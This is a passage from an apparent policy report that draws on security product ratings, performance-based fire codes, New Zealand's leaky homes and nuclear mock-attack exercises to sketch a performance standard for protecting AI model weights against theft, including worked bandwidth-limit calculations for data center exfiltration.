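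For products that face skilled attackers, the evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, secret information and equipment it requires, and for how difficult it is to get access. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), with specialized equipment (4) and moderately difficult access (4), and needs only public information (0). It scores 18. On the general scale, 14 to 19 points means that the attacker needs "moderate" potential, so the product's maker could claim only that it resists weaker attackers.

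Suppose the expert then publishes a program that carries out the attack. Someone with ordinary technical skills (3) can repeat it within a day (0), using the same equipment and access. The score falls to 11, one band lower, although the product has not changed.

Software can't have a TL-30 rating mainly because the test for safes counts only the time spent attacking, not the time spent studying the drawings. That works for a safe because steel still takes time to cut once the burglar knows where to cut it. With software, finding a flaw may take months, but using it may take seconds. A software rating therefore has to estimate how hard the flaw is to find, and a laboratory can't measure that by attacking the product for half an hour.

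### Attempts at an Underwriters Laboratories for software

In January 1999, a member of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, proposed a "Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories" to test security products independently. In the mid-2010s Peiter Zatko, another L0pht member, and Sarah Zatko founded the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a nonprofit. It scored finished programs automatically, for example by checking whether the developer had switched on standard protections. The method was inexpensive, covered large numbers of programs and didn't need the manufacturers' consent. However, the scores measured whether developers had followed good practice, which is only loosely related to how long a program would resist a determined attacker.

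The government's version was the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras. The Federal Communications Commission approved the program in March 2024 and chose UL Solutions as its lead administrator. In 2025 the commission investigated UL Solutions' ties to China, and the company withdrew in December, before the label reached stores. Even a successful label for home cameras would have done little for a data center facing foreign intelligence services, but the episode shows that a respected laboratory and government backing may not be enough to start a rating system.

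### How ratings age

The 1919 furnace curve is still a reasonable way to compare walls because fire still burns the same way. Physical security ratings become outdated somewhat faster because BRE Global adds tools to its tests as burglars adopt them. The lightest tool kit in the 2020 standard includes a universal key and a cargo strap, which the previous issue did not allow. A door that passed under the old list may still be strong, but nobody has tested it against the new tools.

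Old safes mostly wear out before new attacks make them obsolete. The US government is withdrawing approval from containers that carry the label design used before 1990, and will finish in October 2028 for cabinets and October 2035 for vault doors. The office that oversees the protection of classified information cites wear, breakage and a shortage of spare parts in its notice, and doesn't mention any new attack (ISOO, 2026).

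Security certifications for computing equipment can fail much more suddenly. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, showed that a person with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could recover secret keys from them. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluators were specialists with access to the designs, so more of the same testing might not have found the flaw either.

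In the fall of 2025, two research groups broke confidential computing, a set of chip features meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections on Intel and AMD server processors with about $50 of equipment. TEE.fail, which followed from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company, affected newer Intel and AMD systems and used equipment that cost under $1,000. It also let an attacker fake the proof that an Nvidia AI chip was running in protected mode. Both attacks required physical access to the machine.

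Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks lay outside their threat model, the list of attacks that the product is designed to resist. This was true, and customers could have read it beforehand. A TL-30 rating that covers only the front of a safe has the same kind of limit. But people buy confidential computing largely to process secret data in someone else's building, where a stranger may have physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues list this exclusion among the gaps between commercial AI chips and SL5. The equipment for either attack would fit the $1,000 budget of RAND's SL1 attacker, although most amateurs would lack the necessary skill and access.

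AI is shortening the time it takes to exploit a flaw after it is disclosed. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent based on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 13 of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. In August 2025, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported an AI system that could write a working exploit for a published vulnerability in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar. Models have become much stronger since then.

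AI isn't the only cause, because attackers were speeding up before models could help them much. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. Whatever the cause, a certificate process that takes a year is harder to justify when an attacker needs five days, let alone 15 minutes.

### Which parts of a data center a laboratory could rate

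A laboratory rating works best for a product that has a narrow job and a stable design, and that takes real effort to attack each time, even after someone has worked out how. The parts of an AI data center differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Component | Existing ratings | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, doors and enclosures | UL 687, LPS 1175, government container classes | Good |
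| Network encryptors and key-storage devices | FIPS 140-3 | Good, if patches can be approved quickly |
| Encrypted drives | FIPS 140-3 | Good for a stolen drive, poor for one in use |
| AI chips | No general rating for physical attacks | Mixed |
| Management software and the cluster as a whole | Common Criteria for some parts | Poor |
| Staff | None | Poor |

NIST's list of modules awaiting validation already includes drives, routers and the hardware security modules that companies use to store keys, so an operator can buy much of its encryption equipment with a certificate. However, NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that the program doesn't assess a supplier's ownership, reputation or supply-chain risks. An encryptor from a company controlled by a hostile government could pass every test, so the buyer has to investigate the manufacturer separately.

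AI chips are harder to test. A laboratory can check whether a chip blocks the server from reading its memory, and the result should hold for every chip of the same design. But the manufacturer may be unable to fix a flaw discovered after the chips are sold. IAPS points out that independent researchers struggle to study these chips because the designs are secret. Certification could require the manufacturer to show the laboratory its designs in confidence, as LPS 1175 does with door drawings.

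The software that manages a cluster changes constantly, and its security depends heavily on how the operator configures it. Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into zones for access, management, computing and storage. Even if a laboratory approved a product in each zone, an attacker might get through because someone connected two of the products carelessly. People are even less suitable for ratings. One guard's refusal of a bribe in a test is weak evidence of how the guard on the next shift would respond, or how the same guard would respond after a divorce. Operators need to test software and staff in place, as part of testing the whole site.

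### Whether expiry dates would solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to give every rating an expiry date and retest the product when the rating expires. Certification of cryptographic modules already works this way. A FIPS 140-3 certificate remains active for five years, according to NIST, which then moves it to a "historical" list. Every certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 was due to move there after September 21, 2026. Much like grandfathering in fire codes, agencies should not put historical modules in new systems but may keep them in existing ones after assessing the risk.

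Expiry dates help with problems that develop slowly. They force manufacturers to meet newer test methods and give owners a deadline for replacing worn equipment. Retesting can also catch a factory whose quality has slipped. In 2017 the US government removed Fedsafes from its list of approved manufacturers because its Class 5 cabinets had given inconsistent results in periodic retests and the company had not resolved the problem. But the cabinets already in use kept their approval. A security standard would need to specify what happens to installed equipment when a retest fails, because that is the equipment a thief will attack.

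Expiry dates are much less useful when a new attack is discovered suddenly. A five-year certificate could become worthless in its second week but remain valid for almost five more years. Shorter certificates help, but they require much more testing. If 1,000 products hold five-year certificates, laboratories must retest about 200 a year. With one-year certificates they must retest all 1,000, and if reviews took as long as Amazon's did, each certificate would expire before its renewal arrived. Kent, Fussell and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviewers have struggled to keep up even with the present volume. Their project aims to automate parts of the work, which would make frequent retesting more realistic for software.

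A rating system for AI data centers would also need a way to respond to attacks discovered between tests. The certifier should be able to suspend a rating on the day it confirms an attack, and tell every registered owner. NIST can already revoke a certificate, after which nobody may use it to show compliance. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw should be able to keep a provisional rating for the patched version while the laboratory tests it, so that customers no longer have to choose between the fix and the certificate. A hurried patch may introduce a new flaw, but leaving a published one unfixed is usually worse.

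Provisional ratings won't help with a chip that nobody can patch, and replacing every chip in a large cluster could take years. The operator would have to make up for the weakness with other protections. BRE Global suggests something similar for doors. It expects buyers to get ten minutes of delay from two five-minute barriers more often than from a single very strong barrier. If a chip's maker excludes physical attacks from its security claims, the operator could put the chip in an enclosure rated against both forced and surreptitious entry. That would stop or delay an intruder, but a technician with a key could still open the enclosure, so the operator would also need the two-person rule.

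## Performance-based fire design

Performance-based design covers the whole building, while a rating describes one product tested on its own. Guests can still get trapped in a hotel full of rated products if it has too few stairs, or if smoke fills the lobby before people upstairs notice anything.

### From fixed rules to stated aims

In the early 1970s, engineers at the General Services Administration, which builds and manages offices for the US government, began to plan fire safety in tall buildings as a system. They set a goal, such as a given probability of keeping a fire on the floor where it started, and worked out which combination of walls, sprinklers and alarms would meet it. Meacham's history of the subject also includes Operation Breakthrough, a program in which the Department of Housing and Urban Development studied the same idea for houses.

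Hospitals soon put this thinking to practical use. An old hospital may have corridor walls that fail the current code, and the owner can't easily rebuild them while patients are using the corridors. The National Bureau of Standards therefore developed a points scheme called the Fire Safety Evaluation System (one of the methods covered in Meacham, 1998, *Evolution of Performance-Based Codes and Fire Safety Design Methods*). An assessor scores 13 features of the hospital, including its walls, doors, alarms and sprinklers, and compares the totals with those the scheme requires. Points for sprinklers can make up for points lost on weak corridor walls. Experts set the points largely by judgment, so the totals look more exact than they are, but the scheme let hospitals trade one safeguard for another openly.

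Whole countries then adopted performance-based codes. England replaced many of its detailed building rules with functional requirements in 1985. The 1991 version required escape routes "capable of being safely and effectively used at all material times" and gave no distances or widths. The Netherlands made a similar change in 1987. New Zealand passed its Building Act in 1991, and its new code took effect at the start of 1993. Sweden followed in 1994 and Australia in 1996.

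These codes varied considerably in precision, even within a single code. New Zealand's code required walls between homes to reach a sound transmission class of at least 55, which a laboratory can measure. For wall linings, it required resistance to fire "to a degree appropriate to" factors such as the number of occupants and the distance to the exit, so the designer had to determine the degree.

The United States had no national code to rewrite. In April 1996, the Society of Fire Protection Engineers brought together building officials, owners, insurers, laboratories and others to discuss whether to follow the other countries. Meacham reports in *Concepts of a Performance-based Building Regulatory System for the United States* that they agreed to add a performance-based option and keep the prescriptive rules. The group expected only 5 to 15 percent of buildings to use the new option. They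 also agreed that qualified people should turn the general goals into numbers, but could not agree on who was qualified.

The society published an engineering guide in 2000, the same year as the International Code Council's performance code. The Council's committee borrowed the code's structure from New Zealand. Its chairman came from the building department of Clark County, Nevada, which had experience with the unusual buildings on the Las Vegas Strip. The committee also adopted an idea from California's structural engineers by using a table to set the tolerable damage according to the building's importance and the size of the event. For example, a very large event is allowed to cause severe damage to a building in the lowest importance group, but only moderate damage to one in the highest.

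### Why governments and designers wanted the change

Some of the pressure for performance-based design came from architects. Prescriptive codes control smoke largely by dividing a building into compartments, but an atrium joins many floors and an airport terminal needs large open halls. Better doors alone could not make such spaces comply. Fans, sprinklers and early alarms might make them just as safe, but someone had to show that they would.

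The move to performance-based design also had economic motives. The 1996 group thought the existing American system made owners pay for redundant protection, and it hoped clearer goals would show what each safeguard was for. It also wanted to encourage new materials, help American firms compete abroad and win more recognition for fire protection engineering as a profession. The engineers' society that convened the group had an obvious interest in that recognition. In England and Australia, the change was part of a wider push by governments to deregulate or make the economy more efficient.

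Performance-based design depended on better fire science. In 1905, an official who wanted to approve an atrium would have had little besides the architect's word to judge whether it was safe. Researchers began to model fires on computers in the 1970s, and engineers first applied the models to real projects in the late 1980s. In *International Experience In The Development And Use Of Performance-Based Fire Safety Design*, Meacham (2000) credits this progress in science and computing, along with the change in regulation, with making fire engineering an accepted discipline.

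### Alternative means of compliance

All these systems keep prescriptive rules as acceptable solutions. American codes also have an older and narrower route for unusual cases, a clause on alternative materials and methods. It lets the official approve something the code doesn't provide for if the applicant shows that it is at least equivalent to what the code requires. A hotel might use this route for a single glass wall and follow the prescriptive rules everywhere else. According to Facilitiesnet's *Performance Based Fire Safety Design* (2017), codes allowed performance-based approaches for some time before the text specifically recognized them.

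Equivalence is hard to prove because prescriptive rules seldom state their purpose. A code may limit the distance to an exit without specifying how far smoke may have spread by the time the last person gets there. As Meacham noted in 1996, a designer can easily show that a building meets the distance limit, but not that it meets the limit's objective. An applicant who wants to exceed the limit must first guess what level of safety it was meant to provide.

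### How an engineer makes the case

Performance-based design starts with a meeting where the engineer, the owner, the building official and often the fire service agree on what the design must achieve and how they will judge it. In Hong Kong, engineers call this stage a qualitative design review. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) describes it as setting the objectives, fire scenarios, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis before the detailed work begins. Agreeing on the criteria early makes it harder for the engineer to choose whichever ones the design happens to pass.

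A performance-based code then has to define "people can escape safely" in measurable terms. New Zealand's current method, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *C Protection from Fire Verification Method C/VM2* (2025), sets limits at a height of two meters for the dose of toxic gas, the dose of heat, and how far people can see through the smoke. The available safe escape time runs from ignition until conditions first breach one of these limits, usually visibility. In a space with sprinklers and no more than 1,000 people, only the toxic gas limit applies, so the designer has a longer available time for the same smoke.

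The engineer also needs a design fire, an assumed fire against which to test the building. For most buildings, the New Zealand method assumes that the heat output grows with the square of the time:

Q = 0.0469t²

Q is the heat output in kilowatts and t is the time in seconds. The fire produces about 170 kilowatts after one minute and 4,200 after five. For goods stacked between three and five meters high, the method assumes a fire that grows four times as fast. In the calculation, sprinklers stop the fire from growing, but it keeps burning at the rate it had reached.

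The engineer next proposes a trial design with a specific number of exits, alarms and fans. A computer model estimates how smoke would spread through it. The simpler kind, a zone model, treats each room as a layer of hot smoke above a layer of cooler air. The more complex kind divides the space into many small cells and calculates how gas and heat move between them, which can take days. The engineer compares the result with the required safe escape time (the time people need to get out). If the design fails, the engineer changes it and tests it again.

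Finally, the official decides whether to approve the design. Few building departments can check a smoke simulation themselves, and many countries require a second engineer to review performance-based designs. The quality of the first engineer's work depends partly on the country's rules about who may practice. American engineers need a license, and France restricts the work to approved organizations. Meacham found that nearly anyone could practice in some other countries.

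### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hotel ballroom holds 150 people, and the smoke model gives an available time of 300 seconds. The required time has four parts:

| Stage | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fire | Assumed | 60 |
| Delay before people start to leave | Assumed | 90 |
| Walking to the exit | 45 m ÷ 1.2 m per second | 38 |
| Queueing at the doors | 150 people ÷ (1.8 m × 1.3 people per meter per second) | 64 |
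| **Required time** | | **252** |

The design passes by 48 seconds. But people may walk more slowly than expected or stop to look for a friend, so engineers often multiply the required time by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the required time becomes 378 seconds and the design fails by 78 seconds.

Much depends on details that the engineer and the reviewer have to settle. Adding the walking and queueing times assumes that nobody starts to queue until the last person arrives. New Zealand's method counts only the longer of the two when people leave the room where the fire started, because those near the door are already going through it while the others walk. That cuts the required time to 214 seconds, or 321 with the safety factor, which still fails. If the engineer instead adds both times but applies the factor only to them, on the grounds that the other two figures are already cautious,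 the total is 303 seconds and the design fails by three seconds. The Hong Kong benchmark requires "an appropriate margin", which doesn't settle how to apply the factor.

The calculation is more useful for showing what to improve. Doubling the door width halves the queue and reduces the original total to 220 seconds, or 330 with the full safety factor, which is still too long. If better detectors also cut detection time by 30 seconds, the total with the factor falls to 285 seconds and the design passes. The owner would not have learned from a prescriptive rule about door width that better detectors could bring the design within the limit.

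The 90-second delay is the longest part of the calculation and one of the hardest to predict. If the guests finish their conversations and take 140 seconds to react, the original design fails even before a safety factor is added. Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, pointed out that engineers need to include every stage of the calculation to get a realistic answer, but understand some stages much better than others.

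Equipment failure can change the result just as easily. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), for a planned particle accelerator, requires the time available for escape to exceed the time needed in every scenario. It normally assumes that detectors find the fire within 120 seconds. Some scenarios in which detection failed, and so no automatic response started, did not meet the requirement.

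### The Dalmarnock fire test

In July 2006, researchers set fire to a living room in a 23-story building in Glasgow to test how well engineers could predict a realistic fire. The room held a sofa, desks, computers and loaded bookcases. The researchers lit a wastepaper basket beside the sofa and recorded the temperature at more than 270 points. *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) compared the measurements with forecasts from seven teams that used fire models in their professional work.

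The teams knew far more than a designer normally would. They had the dimensions of the room, 50 photographs, a description of every piece of furniture, and measurements from a laboratory fire involving an identical sofa. They also knew that the researchers had broken a window 800 seconds after ignition. The organizers gave them news reports and a short video taken mostly from outside, but withheld the measurements from the test fire. The University of Edinburgh's team submitted its input before the test fire.

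The room reached flashover, the point at which most exposed materials catch fire, after 300 seconds. The teams submitted ten simulations. Nine put flashover at 80, 180, 180, 200, 290, 720, 840, 850 and 850 seconds, and the tenth never reached it. The simulation with the closest time, 290 seconds, gave a peak smoke temperature of 500°C when the real figure was 750°C. Another came within about 10 percent of the fire's heat output but put flashover two minutes too early.

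Natural variation between fires can't explain much of this scatter. The researchers burned an identical room two floors below with very different ventilation, and it took the same time to reach flashover, to within ten seconds. Eight of the ten simulations also used the same program. Rein and colleagues concluded that most of the scatter came from the users' input data and assumptions, especially about how the fire would spread from one object to the next.

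Late forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make designers think people have more time to escape than they do. Five of the ten simulations predicted flashover at least seven minutes late or not at all, and a safety factor of 1.5 would not cover such an error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to designers, though, because smoke usually makes a room dangerous before flashover, and the organizers had asked for the most accurate forecast rather than a cautious one. Designers normally assume a fast-growing fire and calculate where the smoke goes, rather than trying to predict how a sofa will ignite a bookcase.

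Rein and colleagues thought models could do this second job well, at least away from the flames, once the growth of the fire was known, but the evidence is mixed. They mention another exercise, involving a bedroom fire and ten models, in which the results still scattered significantly when users received the measured heat output. *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (Rein, Jahn and Torero, 2011) describes a later attempt to reproduce the Glasgow fire with the measurements in hand. After adjusting the uncertain inputs, the modelers matched the average temperature of the smoke layer to within 10 to 50 percent, but temperatures at particular points were off by 20 to 200 percent. Beard (2008), in *Reliability of computer models in fire safety design*, described a similarly wide scatter between users and worried that designers were adopting unacceptable options as a result.

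### The argument over comparing escape times

Vytenis Babrauskas, Joseph Fleming and Don Russell raised a more basic objection in 2010, when they called the comparison of escape times "a flawed concept". Their main complaint was that it treats people rather like robots that pause briefly after the alarm and then head for the best exit. People who die in fires have usually behaved differently, perhaps because they were asleep, drunk or disabled, or went back for a child. A building can therefore pass the calculation without protecting the people most likely to need protection. The three also feared that regulators would accept less protection because an ideal occupant could manage with it.

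The simplest reply is to put more realistic people into the calculation. A designer can assume a ten-minute delay for a sleeping guest or a slower walking speed for someone on crutches. Engineers have also refined the smoke side of the comparison. *A waypoint based approach to visibility in performance based fire safety design* (2024) replaces the single available time for a room with a map of when people at each point could no longer see well enough to follow the route. A guest beside the exit may have minutes longer to escape than one in the far corner.

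These improvements answer the objection only if designers adopt them even when doing so makes a design harder to approve. Someone has to decide how slow a guest to plan for, and the owner would rather not pay for an extra stair for a guest who may never come. Even a crude calculation can still help compare two designs, since a wider door helps slow people as well as fast ones.

### Leaky homes in New Zealand

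The best-known failure of performance-based building rules involved leaking houses in New Zealand. In the mid-1990s, people there began to buy Mediterranean-style houses with flat outer walls, balconies and no eaves, although New Zealand is much wetter than the Mediterranean. Builders often fixed the cladding directly to the timber frame, with no gap for water to drain, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. Rain blew in through cracks and joints, stayed trapped behind the cladding and rotted the frames.

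Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that about 42,000 homes had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. The firm put the cost of dealing with them at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices. Zuccollo and Hensen's *Weathertight buildings* (2012) reports that previous reviews had blamed the performance-based law.

Vague objectives are one possible explanation. The code required walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, but did not specify how a designer should prove in advance that a new kind of wall would do so. Meacham warns that performance codes without numbers or good guidance can lead to failures and large variations in quality. But a rotten wall plainly breaks even a vague rule, and a writer in the trade magazine Building Today insisted that not one leaky building had complied with the code. If the writer is right,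 the code was clear enough to show afterwards that the houses violated it, but nobody had used it to stop them from being built.

Accountability was weak. The 1991 Act let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve and inspect buildings, which gave certifiers a reason to be lenient to win customers. When the government reviewed the system in 2009, when a newer law was in force, it found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the approving authority was. Owners who sued often found that the builder had gone out of business, which left the council to pay. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that councils had no good way to tell the rest of the country about failures such as rotting walls, and that nobody clearly had the job of analyzing them.

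*Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) found similar gaps in the regulation of fire safety, food and nuclear plants when governments moved away from prescribing actions. May thought the leaks would probably have started under the old New Zealand rules too, but that someone would have caught the problem before it became a crisis. Layton quotes an earlier article in which May pointed out that British Columbia and the United States had moisture problems with new building materials under quite different regulatory systems.

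Layton also argues that the reform as a whole may have cost the country much less than NZ$11.3 billion, or even paid for itself. He converts the bill to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs at 8 percent a year, and removes taxes and the cost of leaks that would have happened anyway. After adding an allowance for other buildings, he arrives at about NZ$1.4 billion. The country put up buildings worth NZ$77 billion between 1993 and 2005, so he calculates that a productivity gain of about 1.8 percent would have covered the loss. However, he discounts the repairs but not the buildings. Discounting both raises the necessary gain to a little over 3 percent, which is still possible. His figure also leaves out illness and stress, and most of the families with rotten houses did not gain from cheaper construction.

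### New Zealand fixes the scenarios again

Fire designs had a related weakness, because the code left each engineer to choose which fire to design for, the criteria and the safety margin. Structural engineers have agreed on which wind and snow loads to design for, but Meacham notes that fire engineers never reached the same agreement about fires, so two competent engineers could assess the same building and reach opposite conclusions. Several countries decided they had given designers too little guidance, particularly on fire, and some, including New Zealand, wrote more detailed methods.

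By December 2013, New Zealand was already on the third amendment of its fire verification method. The second edition took effect in July 2025. A designer who uses it must satisfy ten scenarios:

| Scenario | How the designer usually shows compliance |
|---|---|
| Fire blocks an exit | Check whether a second exit is necessary |
| Fire starts in an empty room and threatens people elsewhere | Compare escape times, or add fire barriers or sprinklers |
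| Fire starts in a concealed space | Add barriers, sprinklers or automatic detection |
| Fire smolders | Install smoke detectors and an alarm |
| Fire spreads to a neighboring property | Calculate the heat reaching it |
| Fire climbs the outside of the building | Use suitable cladding and construction |
| Fire spreads quickly over wall and ceiling linings | Use suitable materials |
| Firefighters have to enter | Provide safe access |
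| A severe fire starts in the worst place | Compare escape times |
| Part of the fire protection fails | Repeat the comparison under changed assumptions |

Most of these need little or no computer modeling. When the engineer needs a model, the method supplies many of the inputs, including how the fire grows. It assumes that ordinary windows fall out when the smoke layer reaches 500°C or the fire runs short of air. It also sets how many people to expect in each kind of room, from one for every 0.6 square meters of dance floor to one for every 25 square meters of computer server room. Engineers must use the method's figures for smoke detectors even if the owner plans to buy more sensitive ones.

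Designers no longer choose how fast the fire grows, a choice that was the main source of scatter at Dalmarnock. An official can check many of the inputs against a table, and an engineer who wants to assume a gentler fire has to justify the change through a separate route called an alternative solution. The rule now prescribes the test, but the designer still decides how the building will cope with the fire.

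Australia's 2019 code also introduced fixed scenarios. For several of them, ABCB's *Design scenarios*, from the board that writes the code, asks designers to show that their building is at least as safe as one that follows the ready-made solutions. That gives the engineer a definite building to compare with, but it carries over whatever level of safety the old rules happened to provide.

Fixed scenarios cover only the hazards the committee thought of, and a designer can tune a building to pass them. The New Zealand ministry recognized some of these limits and excluded buildings where a standard fire or an immediate evacuation would be unrealistic. The method does not cover hospitals, stadiums, tunnels, major transport terminals, the largest shopping malls or towers above 60 meters. These are among the buildings for which architects most wanted performance-based design, and engineers still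 have to negotiate the scenarios for them case by case.

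## A performance standard for weight theft

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard has no equivalent of the escape-time calculation that fire engineers use to judge a whole building. A similar calculation for weight theft would need an objective, an assumed attacker, a criterion and a way to prove that a site meets it.

### Objective and attacker

The objective could be that no usable copy of the weights leaves the site. A site could lose an encrypted file and still meet this objective if the thief doesn't have the key. But a thief may be content with a copy that works somewhat less well than the original, so the standard would have to define how good a copy must be to count as usable, perhaps by its scores on agreed tests. Any threshold would be a judgment, like the smoke limits in New Zealand's fire method. The objective covers only copying, so distillation would need separate rules.

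New Zealand's method gives the engineer a design fire. The security equivalent is a design basis threat, which states the numbers, tools and skills of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. RAND's five levels already give a number of people, a length of time and a budget for each attacker. A regulator would also have to decide how many insiders working together a site must be able to defeat, because the two-person rule can stop one bribed employee but not two.

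A design fire specifies what the fire does, including how fast it grows, but a design basis threat specifies only who the attacker is. A realistic test has to let that attacker choose what to do.

### The time criterion

A site passes if copying out the weights takes longer than noticing the transfer and stopping it:

time to copy out > time to detect + time to stop

American rules for chemical plants already included this idea, but not the arithmetic. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) required plants to delay an attack "for a sufficient period of time" to allow a response. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that administered the rules, explained that security staff should be able to respond before the attack succeeded.

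Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a hardware device limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes per second. Copying the weights would take 2,000,000 ÷ 10 = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. Suppose also that staff need 36 hours to notice an improper transfer and another 12 to stop it. The site passes because those 48 hours are about 8 fewer than the copying takes.

Developers often compress their own models to run them more cheaply, usually at some cost in quality. If a thief will accept a compressed copy a quarter of the size, the transfer takes about 14 hours and the site fails by 34. The operator can fix this by slowing the outgoing data or by reacting faster:

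| Copy | Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out | Time to detect and stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 2 TB | 10 MB/s | 56 hours | 48 hours | Passes |
| Compressed, 0.5 TB | 10 MB/s | 14 hours | 48 hours | Fails |
| Compressed, 0.5 TB | 2.5 MB/s | 56 hours | 48 hours | Passes |
| Compressed, 0.5 TB | 10 MB/s | 14 hours | 12 hours | Passes |

Unlike a ballroom fire, a thief can respond to a published calculation, and one who learns of the 56-hour figure has a reason to look for a smaller copy of the weights. Researchers also keep finding better ways to compress models, so a site that passes this year could fail next year even if nothing there changes. The standard would need to specify the size of the smallest usable copy, and that figure would need frequent review.

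Operators can also work backward from the criterion to set the limit on outgoing data, which the SL5 Standard leaves to each of them. Dividing the size of the smallest usable copy (500,000 megabytes) by the time needed to detect and stop a theft (172,800 seconds) gives about 2.9 megabytes per second. With the safety factor of 1.5 that fire engineers often use, the limit falls to about 1.9 megabytes per second. That is still enough for roughly 300,000 words of plain text per second, though a service that produced video would reach the limit much sooner. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail".

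A data center can narrowly pass the standard and still suffer a serious loss. In the first row of the table, staff stop the transfer after 48 hours, when 86 percent of the file has left. If the thief kept that part, a second attempt would need less than 8 hours. The calculation therefore has to include everything that has left since the developer trained the model, rather than restart from zero after each attempt.

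### Proving that a site passes

An engineer can check the copying time by sending test data through the device that limits the transfer speed. Measuring how quickly people react requires drills. Testers could try to move a large, harmless file out of the site without warning the staff, and record when someone notices and when the transfer stops.

The site should use its slowest result, because a thief can choose when to act. If the weekday staff stop the transfer in 10 hours and the holiday staff take 48, the site should use 48 hours rather than the average of 29. A second engineer should review the calculation, because the operator who makes the assumptions also wants the site to pass. Many countries require this kind of review for fire designs.

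### Why averages mislead

A real site has many possible routes out, and each of them has to meet the criterion. Suppose a site has ten routes, and its defenses stop 99 percent of attempts on nine of them but only half on the tenth. The average success rate across the ten routes is about 6 percent. A thief who has found the tenth route succeeds half the time, so the average understates the risk of theft, though it would be a fair summary of ten fire risks.

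Repeated attempts raise the chance of a theft. RAND thinks a leading state can run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year. If it aimed 20 of them at one developer, and each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 18 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since the thief learns from each failure and the developer learns from any it notices.

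Probabilities still have some use. A thief who knows nothing about the site has to guess which route is weak, so keeping the details secret lowers the thief's chance of success from 50 percent towards 6 percent. That protection ends once an insider reveals the weak route. An operator who has to choose what to fix should start with the tenth route, and would gain almost nothing by improving the other nine from 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

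### Insiders and transfers that nobody notices

The criterion assumes that someone eventually notices the theft. If nobody does, the thief will finish copying, however low the limit on outgoing data is. An operator could reduce this risk with a fixed monthly allowance that applies whether or not anyone suspects a theft. If a device let out only 100 gigabytes a month, a 500-gigabyte copy would take five months. The allowance would only delay the theft, so it would help most with models that lose their value quickly.

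Insiders can make every term in the formula unreliable. An employee's transfer may look like ordinary work and raise no alarm. The employee may be one of the people who respond to alarms. And a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out the door. For these cases the standard has to require specific measures instead, such as vetting, searches and the two-person rule, even though no one can calculate whether they are sufficient.

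### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants already have to defeat a design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics, and a plant's guards must be able to stop them from causing a release of radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also keep people from stealing highly enriched uranium. The federal rule for such material resembles a performance standard for weights, because it sets a general objective and then requires a system designed to protect against stated threats of theft and sabotage.

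The NRC tests the guards with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at each site every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these worked in 2025. Inspectors walked the site, learned where the guards would stand, and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weak points, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force carried out the scenarios with simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards protected the real plant.

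The attackers' aim was to "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC gave each exercise one of four grades:

- Effective: the guards carried out the protective strategy as the approved plans required.
- Marginal: the attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it.
- Ineffective: the guards failed to show that they could carry out the strategy.
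- Indeterminate: something went wrong with the exercise itself, so nobody could judge the result.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The number of ineffective exercises had stayed between zero and two a year since 2018.

These grades would suit weight theft well. The target set could be a usable copy of the weights and the key that decrypts it. If testers got the file but not the key, the result would be marginal, and the operator would learn more from it than from a simple pass.

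The consequences of failure are mild. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the NRC's lowest category of significance. The NRC says that plants fix such weaknesses promptly, and a regulator that punished every failure might get less honest tests. But the public cannot tell from a green finding alone that the guards lost the exercise.

### The fight over who runs the tests

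Early results were much worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Mock attackers succeeded at 27 of them, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, writes that the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the testing program, which the NRC did that summer. The NRC had to bring the program back after staff members leaked their objections to the press.

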